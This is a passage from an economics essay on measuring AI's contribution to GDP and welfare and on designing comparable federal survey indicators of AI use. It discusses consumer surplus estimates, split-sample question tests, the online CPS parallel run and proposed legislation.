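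Byrne and his co-authors class the use of free online services as production outside the market. A person who spends an evening on Facebook combines a phone and an internet connection with their own time, much as someone does when watching television or playing football with their children. Such production makes people better off, but it doesn't mean that businesses have become more efficient. Their adjustments for better internet access and online shopping added only about 0.05 percentage points more to annual growth after 2004 than before, while growth slowed by more than 1.75 points.

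The later choice experiments produced much larger values than the studies Syverson reviewed. At $17,530 a year, search engines alone would be worth twice the missing $8,400. But people already had search engines and email in 2004, so only the improvement since then could help explain the slowdown. Facebook was almost entirely new, and it added 0.05 to 0.11 points a year. Filling a gap of 1.5 points would take 14 to 30 largely unrelated services, each as valuable as Facebook. Syverson's second test is weaker than it was in 2016, but his other tests don't depend on how much users value the internet. Neither do Byrne and his colleagues' corrections for computers.

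### Valuing free content at cost

A more cautious way to include free services is to value them at what they cost to provide, as statisticians do for many public services. One version treats advertising as barter, in which households watch advertisements in return for content. The advertising money that finances the content then counts as household consumption.

Byrne and colleagues found that counting free services funded by online advertising would make little difference to GDP growth, because spending on that advertising was relatively small. Suppose, hypothetically, that free online services cost 0.4% of GDP and grow by 15% a year while the rest of the economy grows by 4%. By the formula for a newly counted asset, including them adds 0.4% × (15 − 4), or about 0.04 percentage points, to growth. Consistency would also require counting free television and radio, and if these lost advertising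 to the internet, the addition to growth would be smaller.

This method fits the rest of GDP better than consumer surplus does, because it relies on money that someone spent. However, it can miss growth in the use of a digital service, which costs almost nothing to copy. If a free encyclopedia doubles its readership, its costs may barely change, so its measured output hardly rises.

AI costs more to provide than an encyclopedia because every answer uses computing power. But the computing that Korinek and McKelvey attribute to running trained models in 2025 was worth only about 0.35% of American GDP, and free users accounted for only part of that.

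Coyle and Poquiz also mention using the price of the paid version as a proxy for the value of the free one. If a subscription costs $20 a month, each free user would add $240 a year to consumption. This probably overstates the free version's value, because free versions usually do less and most of their users have chosen not to pay $20.

### What free AI is worth to its users

More than nine in ten ChatGPT users paid nothing for it in May 2025. It had about 15.5 million subscribers out of an estimated 400 million weekly users. Coyle and Poquiz put the paying share at about 3%, although those figures give nearly 4%.

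Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for a sum between $1 and $500. To estimate the average monthly value, they added up the share of users who would refuse each amount from zero to $500. They then multiplied this average by 12 and by the number of adult users to get an annual total.

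| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average value per user, a month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
| Median value per user, a month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| Users | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Consumer surplus, a year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

The same research group earlier estimated a surplus of $97 billion for 2024, when the main AI companies' American revenue from generative AI was about $7 billion, according to Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025). The latest estimate, for July 2026, is $183 billion. Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?* reports that the value per user fell slightly between March and July, so all of the increase in those months came from new users. The value per user may have fallen because late adopters use AI less, since frequency of use was the strongest predictor of value in the survey.

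A minority of users account for most of the $172 billion annual surplus. If everyone valued AI at the March median of $11.48, the surplus would be about $16 billion a year. The $500 limit also affects the estimate, because 12% of respondents refused even that offer. If all of them valued AI at $1,000, the average would rise by $60 and the surplus would rise to about $255 billion.

Unlike the Facebook offers, these questions were hypothetical, so respondents didn't risk losing access to a chatbot if they named a low price, or missing out on a month's payment if they refused a high offer. The sample may also include unusually keen users. A quarter had a paid subscription, many times the share among ChatGPT users in 2025. However, the survey covered all AI tools and counted subscriptions paid for by employers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that any bias is likely to be similar in each survey,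 so the growth is more reliable than the level.

Adding the surplus to GDP would also count some benefits twice. Nearly half the respondents used AI for work, and those who did valued it more. If a consultant would refuse $300 to give up AI because it helps her earn more, GDP already includes the work her clients pay for. The survey doesn't separate the value of AI at work from its value in private life.

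Even without a deduction for work, the $183 billion surplus is only about 0.6% of American GDP. Its increase of $67 billion in a year would add roughly 0.2 percentage points to annual growth under the simpler GDP-B method, two to four times Facebook's estimated effect. That is large enough to matter in a measure of welfare, but too small to turn weak growth into strong growth.

### Unpaid work at home

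GDP leaves out most services that people produce for their own households, such as cooking, cleaning and looking after children. Coyle and Poquiz expect AI to move work across the boundary between the market and the home. If a family stops paying an accountant $300 and prepares its tax return with a free chatbot, GDP falls by $300 unless something replaces the accountant's lost business. If the family had always done its own return, the chatbot would save it time without changing GDP.

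Coyle and Poquiz compare these savings with those from the washing machine, which the economist Ha-Joon Chang has argued changed the world more than the internet did. GDP included the sale of the machine but not the hours it freed, unless people used them for paid work.

Some countries publish satellite accounts that estimate the value of unpaid work. They usually multiply the hours by the wage of someone who does similar work for pay, which creates the same problem as valuing software by programmers' pay. Suppose a household spends 100 hours a year on bills, forms and travel bookings, and the comparable wage is $20 an hour. The account values this work at $2,000. If AI cuts the time to 40 hours and the household still completes the same tasks, the value falls to $800.

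If a family hands its paperwork to a chatbot, existing household accounts would record a drop in the family's production, just as if it had stopped doing the paperwork. To correct this, statisticians would have to count completed tasks or include what the software and machines contribute. Coyle and Poquiz recommend new measures of household productivity and household capital, but they don't estimate how much unpaid work AI already does.

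## Designing AI indicators that stay comparable

Coyle and Poquiz want new measures of household production, and American agencies and politicians want new measures of AI. Each new series is a chance to avoid the breaks that have damaged older ones, but some already have figures that aren't comparable over time. The Census Bureau's household pulse survey put AI use at 57% in June 2025 and 55% in March 2026, but these figures can't show a trend because they measure different things. The 57% counts adults who said that someone in their household had used AI in the past two months, according to USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI — and how?*. The 55% counts workers who had used AI on the job for at least one of 11 tasks, according to the Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026).

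### A fixed core and a changing module

A lasting set of indicators needs a few core questions that an agency never changes without measuring the effect. For firms, these could be whether the business used AI in the past two weeks and roughly what share of its staff did. Coyle and Poquiz point out that most surveys record only whether a firm uses AI, so they provide little information about how much it uses.

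Everything around the question has to stay fixed too, including the period it covers. In the Census Bureau's March survey, 30% of the workers who used AI at work had not used it in the past week, so the same answers give a usage rate of 55% for any use but roughly 39% for the past week. A Gallup poll of 23,717 employees, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work*, found that 50% used AI at some point during a year but 28% used it daily or weekly.

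The answer options a survey offers also affect whether its results are comparable. Coyle and Poquiz compare two British business surveys from 2023 and 2024 in which almost the same share of firms were using or testing AI (20% and 19%). But 60% of firms in one survey said AI was not applicable to them, compared with 51% in the other. An analyst who left those firms out of the total would get adoption rates of 50% and 39%.

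The definition of AI should describe what the software does and avoid brand names. *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, Goldschlag's June 2026 report for the Economic Innovation Group, reprints the definitions that surveys have used. The Census Bureau's latest AI supplement explained generative AI with a list of products that included ChatGPT, Claude and Midjourney, some of which respondents may not recognize in ten years.

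Even the term "AI" is unstable. A September 2026 US order renamed it "Super Intelligence" in reports, websites and other non-statutory documents, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). The order kept the existing legal definition. However, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, which could disrupt comparisons over time more than the change of name. A survey question that described the software in ordinary words would depend less on the official name or definition.

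New uses of AI belong in a rotating module, a temporary set of questions that changes from year to year. A module might ask about AI agents for two years and then drop the subject or move it into the core questions. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, in a response to public comments, said that modules in the American Time Use Survey, which records how people spent a day, come after the regular questions. The same order makes sense for AI surveys, because a list of AI uses placed before a core question could remind people of uses they would otherwise have forgotten.

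Questions about whether AI has changed a firm's headcount also suit a module better than the core. Goldschlag warns that firms will find it harder to separate AI's effects from those of their other investments as their experience with AI grows. The answers could therefore become steadily less reliable even if the wording stayed the same.

### How many replies a comparison needs

When an agency does have to change a core question, it should run both versions at once. The cheapest way is to split an existing sample at random, so that half the respondents see the old wording and half the new. The number of replies needed for each wording is:

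replies = 2 × 1.96² × p × (1 − p) × D ÷ d²

Here p is the expected share answering yes, d is the acceptable margin of error for the difference between the wordings, and 1.96 gives 95% confidence. D, the design effect, allows for weighting and for respondents who resemble each other. It is 1 for a simple random sample and usually higher for a real survey.

About 25% of American firms now report using AI. To measure the effect of a new wording to within one percentage point, if D is 1, the agency needs 2 × 3.84 × 0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 0.01², or about 14,400 replies for each version. The table also shows the numbers for a survey of workers in which 55% use AI.

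| Margin of error for the difference | Replies per wording, firms (25% use AI) | Replies per wording, workers (55% use AI) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 1,600 | 2,100 |
| 2 points | 3,600 | 4,800 |
| 1 point | 14,400 | 19,000 |
| 0.5 points | 57,600 | 76,100 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many replies. The Census Bureau's business survey, the BTOS, receives about 20,000 replies every two weeks, so without extra interviews it could reach a margin of one point in two rounds (four weeks), or in three rounds (six weeks) if D were 1.5.

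These sample sizes give only a 50% chance of detecting a difference as small as the margin. Raising that chance to 80% means replacing 1.96 with 2.80 in the formula, which roughly doubles the number of replies needed.

Small private surveys can't reliably track small changes in AI use. Epoch AI's *One in five workers delegate work to AI* is based on 1,106 employed Americans. Comparing two surveys of that size would not reliably reveal a change of less than about four percentage points in a share near 50%, and results for individual tasks are less precise because they come from even fewer people.

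### Publishing the splice

After a parallel run, the agency should publish the splice factor and its margin of error, so analysts don't each calculate their own. Suppose 10,000 firms answer each version of a question, and 20% report AI use under the old wording and 26% under the new one. The table converts an old reading of 8% using these results, ignoring any error in the reading itself.

| Splice | Factor (95% margin) | Old reading of 8% on the new basis |
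|---|---|---|
| Fixed difference | 6.0 points (4.8 to 7.2) | 14.0% (12.8% to 15.2%) |
| Fixed ratio | 1.30 (1.23 to 1.37) | 10.4% (9.9% to 11.0%) |

The two ranges don't overlap, so the choice of method matters more than sampling error. A larger sample on the same date would not resolve the difference.

Asking both versions of the question again after AI use has grown would help an agency decide how to link the old and new series. If the old wording later gives 28%, a fixed difference of 6 points predicts 34% under the new wording, and a fixed ratio of 1.3 predicts 36.4%. The agency could therefore keep asking a small part of its sample the old question for a year or two, then publish a series linked by whichever rule fits better. It would still have to assume that the same rule held in earlier years.

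### The plan for an online CPS

The CPS, the household survey behind the US unemployment rate, needs a much larger parallel run. BLS says in its *Report to the Appropriations Committees on Modernizing the Current Population Survey* (2026) that the response rate has fallen from just over 90% to just under 70% in 15 years. The sample is the same size as in 1981, although the population it represents has grown by 61%. Twenty years ago the survey could detect a 0.18-percentage-point change in the unemployment rate from one month to the next, but now it needs two months of data to do so.

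BLS and the Census Bureau want to let people answer online, which should limit costs and reach some of those who refuse interviews. But people may answer differently on a screen, which is called a mode effect. Someone who has only read job advertisements might tick a box saying they looked for work, whereas an interviewer would have asked what they did to look. Such answers would raise measured unemployment even if the labour market had not changed.

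The 2025 field test covered 8,000 new respondents and 8,000 former ones, too few to measure mode effects. To measure them, BLS proposes a parallel survey of 45,000 households a month, of which it expects about 40,000 to be eligible. The survey would run for about 18 months. BLS would publish experimental results in the second year and add the online version to the official CPS in the third. It estimates that the whole plan would cost about $60 million a year.

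BLS expects the parallel survey to detect a difference of 0.25 percentage points in the unemployment rate over two months. A rough calculation supports this. BLS reports that fewer than 50 answers can move the official rate by 0.1 points, which implies a sample of just under 50,000 people in the labour force. The parallel survey would have about two-thirds as many. If unemployment were 4% and both surveys were simple random samples, two months of data could detect differences as small as about 0.2 points. The real limit should be somewhat higher, because people in the same household resemble each other and the CPS interviews most households again the following month.

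A quarter of a point is still about 420,000 people, so the overlap needs to be much longer than two months. An 18-month overlap could lower the smallest detectable difference to about 0.08 points (0.25 ÷ √9), but only if the questionnaire stayed the same throughout, and BLS intends to correct problems as they arise. If it made its last change after a year, only six months of the final version would remain, and the smallest detectable difference would be about 0.14 points at best. Britain's ONS has shortened its own useful overlap in the same way. BLS should therefore set a date after which it makes no more changes, and count the overlap from that date.

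The new parallel survey would be nearly four times as large as the one before the 1994 redesign, but size alone would not have prevented the error BLS made then, when most of the measured gap came from the parallel survey itself. The Census Bureau plans to use dedicated staff, which would keep the official CPS from losing interviewers as Britain's LFS did. But dedicated staff may have more time to pursue reluctant households, which could recreate the 1990s problem. The published plan does not include a questionnaire swap to test for this. BLS could solve the problem by having the dedicated staff interview a random third of the parallel survey's households the old way.

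The parallel run would also be a good time to test questions about AI. People who choose to answer online may well use AI more than those who wait for an interviewer, so the switch could affect measured AI use more than measured employment.

### Keeping the answers and the old figures

An agency can repair a break in a data series later if it has kept respondents' original answers. This matters most for occupations. Goldschlag notes that Washington State already requires employers to report an occupation code for each worker in their unemployment insurance records. Codes are easy to count, but each belongs to one version of the occupation list. If the state also kept the job titles, statisticians could reclassify workers from 2025 under the 2028 list.

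Tax returns are another source, because Americans write their occupation on them. Census Bureau researchers and their colleagues have already combined these entries with answers from a large household survey. Job descriptions can identify people, especially in small towns, so agencies would have to store them securely and limit access to approved researchers.

Agencies and researchers should also keep a dated copy of every published version, or vintage, of a series, so that other people can find mistakes caused by mixing vintages. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) revised both AI-related investment and AI-related imports upwards in its second estimate of GDP for the third quarter of 2026. Their contributions to GDP growth were about equal in size and roughly cancelled out, because imports are subtracted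 when GDP is calculated. Someone who updated the investment figure but kept the old import figure would have credited AI with growth that didn't happen.

### A second source for each measure

Every measure also needs a second source. For example, when the LFS stopped measuring British employment reliably, payroll records still provided reliable figures. A good second source has different weaknesses from the first, because two surveys that ask the same badly worded question will produce similar wrong results.

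The definitions must also be close enough to compare. For late 2025, Allen compares the BTOS rate of 18% of firms with a rate of 41% among individuals. Allen describes the 78% from the Atlanta Fed's survey of executives as a share of the workforce, but Goldschlag's chart shows it as a share of businesses. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), the study behind that figure, reports 69% for firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia together. The trends in these surveys can be checked against each other, but the gaps between their levels are not evidence of error.

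The BTOS also asks firms whether they expect to use AI within six months, which provides a partial check on the share that later report using it. A jump far above what firms had expected would suggest a problem with the question. In late 2025 just over 20% expected to use AI, and in the second quarter of 2026 just over 21% reported using it, according to TechInformed's account of a BEA working paper. The check was less reliable in 2023, when firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter but it grew by 14%.

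### What the current proposals would collect

Goldschlag makes 11 recommendations, mostly for improving surveys and records that already exist. He wants AI questions every year in the Annual Business Survey, more frequent BTOS supplements, and a set of AI questions in the CPS. He would also ask employers in the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS) how many people they hired or laid off because of AI.

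Goldschlag's best idea is to link firms' answers about AI to the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, which the Census Bureau compiles from unemployment insurance records. Researchers could then compare hiring at firms that use AI with hiring at other firms, without asking managers to judge what AI had caused. The comparison would still need care, because firms that adopt AI may have been growing faster anyway. He also wants occupations added to these records, which cover millions of workers and appear about three quarters after the events they describe.

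According to FedScoop's *Labor seeks public feedback ahead of nationwide AI survey launch* (2026), the Bureau of Labor Statistics plans to ask people about AI in the American Time Use Survey for two years from January 2027, subject to approval by the Office of Management and Budget. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) invited comments on the proposed questions from July to September. The survey would record whether people use AI and for which tasks, and link their answers to a diary of their day. It could show whether people who use AI spend less time on paid work or housework, including the unpaid paperwork that GDP leaves out. But two years is too short to establish a trend, and the survey would miss the first four years after ChatGPT's release.

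The AI Workforce PREPARE Act, a bill in Congress, would add AI questions to federal surveys, create a research hub and develop benchmarks for which tasks AI can automate. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026) reports that the bill would also require employers to disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff. These disclosures would produce a count of AI-related mass layoffs that no current source offers, but employers might blame AI to impress investors or leave it out to avoid criticism. A change in those incentives would alter the count even if the causes of layoffs stayed the same.

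Other bills overlap with this one. The AI DATA Act would authorise and modernise JOLTS, the ATUS and other BLS surveys (Office of Senator Kelly, 2026). The House Education and Workforce Committee's *AWARE Act* (2026) calls for coordinated data from employers and workers. If each law led to its own definition of AI, the country would collect more data but have fewer figures it could compare. At a Senate hearing in July, Carol Rogers of the Indiana Business Research Center asked for standard definitions, which would cost far less than a new survey and should come first.

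The Bureau of Economic Analysis is working to measure the production of AI. Its director, Arora (2026), promised experimental statistics on the size of the American AI economy by the end of the year, covering data centre construction, algorithm development and energy use. In late November the bureau still planned to publish them in 2026, now under the name "SI economy". They could be a first step towards the satellite account that Highfill and colleagues proposed.

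*Where is AI in GDP statistics?*, a paper from the Peterson Institute for International Economics, argues that agencies should build a satellite account for AI while the sector is still small in dollar terms, so that the account is ready if growth accelerates. A satellite account also suits AI because definitions in this area are unsettled, and BEA can revise the account without causing a break in the GDP series.

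Coyle and Poquiz suggest that labour force surveys ask what people do at work, how long each task takes and which technologies they use. In their example, a news organisation uses AI to draft routine articles and employs fewer reporters, while the remaining editors check the drafts. An occupation count would show fewer journalists but not that the job itself had changed. They also propose tracking electricity use, which is easy to measure and rises with AI use, though more efficient chips would weaken the link.

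*What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (Monroe, 2026), written for the research organisation Equitable Growth, maps existing federal data. Such a map can show which measures rely on a single source.

| Proposal | What it would provide | Main risk to comparability |
|---|---|---|
| Economic Innovation Group | AI questions in existing surveys, linked to employment records | Different surveys may define AI differently |
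| ATUS questions | AI use by task, alongside a diary of the day | Funding or sponsorship may end after two years |
| PREPARE Act | Survey questions, task benchmarks and AI's role in mass layoffs | Employers' incentives may change |
| BEA's programme | Size of AI production | Early methods are likely to change |
| AI satellite account | AI investment and output, separate from GDP | Real growth depends heavily on the deflator |
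| Coyle and Poquiz | Tasks, time and technology within each job | Task lists need regular updates |
| Equitable Growth's map | An inventory of existing federal data | It becomes outdated when surveys change |

### AI companies' usage data

AI companies could provide some of the information about tasks from their records. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have published studies that sort users' conversations into work tasks. The companies' records are far larger than any survey and don't rely on people's memories.

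They also give different results from each other. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) compares the three companies' data with the Real-Time Population Survey, a national online survey of workers. The survey shows each worker the ten tasks rated most important for their occupation in O*NET, the government's database of jobs. Workers select the tasks they regularly do, then those for which they use generative AI.

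No two of the four sources had a correlation above 0.4, so the pattern of tasks in one accounts for at most 16% (0.4 squared) of the variation in another. The ten most common tasks made up 46% to 61% of use in the companies' data, compared with 22% in the survey.

Much of the disagreement seems to come from how the companies classify conversations. When someone asks a chatbot to improve a document, the classifier usually has only the text, not the person's occupation. It is likely to put a lawyer's contract, a nurse's notes on a patient's care and a fundraiser's grant application all under editing. More than 15% of ChatGPT conversations fell under "Edit written materials or documents", although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations for which O*NET lists that task.

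This weakens any measure that uses conversations to estimate which occupations rely on AI, including the two usage scores in BLS's exposure categories. Bick and colleagues suggest sorting conversations by basic activity instead. The sources agree better at that level, and writing is the most common use in both the ChatGPT data and earlier rounds of the survey.

A low correlation doesn't prove that the survey is right. The survey counts workers while the companies count conversations, so someone who uses a chatbot 50 times a day has much more influence on the companies' figures than on the survey's. The survey also shares O*NET's faults. For example, O*NET's task list for software developers includes almost no coding, so the survey could miss AI use in one of the occupations that matter most.

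Usage data are even harder to compare over time. If lawyers moved from one company's chatbot to another's, both companies would report a change in what people use AI for, although overall use had not changed. A new classification model could also shift conversations between categories. To measure this effect, a company could sort the same sample of conversations with the old and new models, if its privacy rules allowed it to keep them.

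Goldschlag recommends that the companies adopt a standard method and share data with statistical agencies, which could match the companies' business customers to agency records. He also warns that a company can stop publishing whenever it no longer sees a benefit. Usage data are therefore better as a second source than as the basis of an official series.

### Ten indicators

The indicators below cover firms, workers and the national accounts, and several already exist. FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (2026) provides a quarterly estimate of the share of work hours saved by AI. It is based on the Real-Time Population Survey, in which people who used generative AI for work in the past week say how many more hours they would have needed without it. The share has risen from 1.6% to 2.2%, according to the FRED Blog. This indicator may not stay useful for long, because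 workers will gradually forget how long their tasks used to take, and new workers will never have known.

The Census Bureau is due to ask firms about AI expenses in the 2025 round of its Annual Integrated Economic Survey. The results will arrive slowly, since by mid-2026 the Bureau had published only the 2023 data. The joint BEA-BLS production account, which the Bureau of Economic Analysis (2026) updated in April, covers output and productivity in each industry up to 2024.

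Measuring AI prices requires at least two series, one for AI work and one for its inputs. The price of AI work of a given quality has fallen fast, but Carollo, Crane and colleagues found in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026) that demand from data centres had pushed up the prices of inputs such as memory chips. A single AI price index could hide both movements.

| Indicator | Definition | Main source; second source | Likely break | Splice |
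|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption by firms | Share of firms using AI for any purpose in the past two weeks, also weighted by employment | BTOS; executive surveys | New wording or examples | Split sample, with results by firm size |
| Adoption by workers | Share of employed people who used AI for work last week | CPS supplement; Real-Time Population Survey | Switch to online answers | Difference measured in the parallel run |
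| Hours saved | Hours saved by AI as a share of hours worked | Real-Time Population Survey; time diaries | Workers no longer know how long tasks took without AI | None reliable; end the series |
| Tasks | Share of workers doing a task who use AI for it | Real-Time Population Survey; company usage data | New O*NET task list | Merge tasks into basic activities |
| Hiring | Hires and departures at firms that use AI, compared with other firms | BTOS linked to employment records; JOLTS | Wider definition of an AI user | Recalculate with both definitions |
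| Occupations | Number of jobs in each detailed occupation | Employment records with job titles; employer survey (OEWS) | 2028 occupation list | Code stored titles from several years under both lists |
| Spending on AI services | Firms' payments for AI subscriptions and usage | Annual Integrated Economic Survey; transaction records | Sellers bundle AI with other software | Ratio from firms that can report both ways |
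| Prices | Cost of completing a fixed set of tasks to a fixed standard, with a separate index for data centre equipment | Sellers' prices and test results; hedonic index | The tasks become too easy or too unlike real work | Price old and new tasks in the same period |
| Investment | Spending on data centres, chips and AI software, before and after subtracting imports | AI satellite account; company accounts | New product categories | Recalculate earlier years from stored detail |
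| Output and productivity | Value added and output per hour by industry | BEA-BLS production account; industry records | 2025 SNA or new deflators | Recalculate earlier years and archive the old version |

None of the ten directly measures AI's effect on jobs or productivity. Goldschlag stresses that published totals can't establish causes by themselves, since an occupation exposed to AI may shrink for other reasons. But researchers studying causes need data that mean the same thing before and after the change in question.

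### Cost, respondents' time and outdated questions

The most obvious objection is cost. The plan for the online CPS would cost about $110 a month for each household in the parallel survey, or about $90 million over 18 months. BLS has told people who wanted more questions in the ATUS that it couldn't afford to expand the survey and that new subjects needed a sponsor. Temporary funding suits a module, but a core question that depends on a sponsor can be dropped when the sponsor loses interest.

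Most of the rules cost much less to follow than a parallel survey. Splitting a sample needs no extra interviews, and storing answers and old releases is cheap. Agencies with little money should start with these cheaper rules. A full parallel run is worth paying for when a whole survey changes, as with the CPS, because hours in the productivity statistics and many estimates of AI's effects depend on the CPS.

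Respondents' time is a more serious limit. An extra minute on the BTOS form would take up about 8,700 hours of firms' time a year, assuming 20,000 replies in each of 26 rounds. It might also discourage some firms from replying, and only 10% to 15% reply now. Losing more replies could outweigh the benefit of the new questions, especially if firms with little interest in AI dropped out first. This is a good reason to keep the core short and use existing records for hiring and pay. The proposed JOLTS question would be particularly demanding, because managers would have to decide which of their hires and layoffs AI had caused.

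The hardest objection to fixed questions is that they become obsolete. Even when the wording stays the same, its meaning shifts as people's idea of AI changes. A firm might count its spam filter as AI one year and as ordinary software the next. Agencies could track this shift by asking a small group of respondents every year whether the same ten products count as AI.

A module can also show when the core question misses too many firms that use AI. Suppose 25% of firms answer yes to the core question, and the module then asks the other 75% about specific uses. If 4% of them report one, the core question misses AI use at 3% of all firms. If that 4% rises to 10% a few years later, the core question misses 7.5% of all firms, and the published trend omits part of the growth in AI use. The agency could set a limit in advance, such as 5% of all firms, and prepare a new core question once the missed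 share exceeds it, so that the decision depends on evidence instead of complaints or a change of government.

Agencies will eventually have to retire some questions. If 95% of firms use AI, a yes-or-no question about use can hardly show further growth, even if its wording has never changed. The share of staff who use AI and the amount a firm spends on it could still rise, but an agency can compare them with earlier years only if it was already collecting them then.
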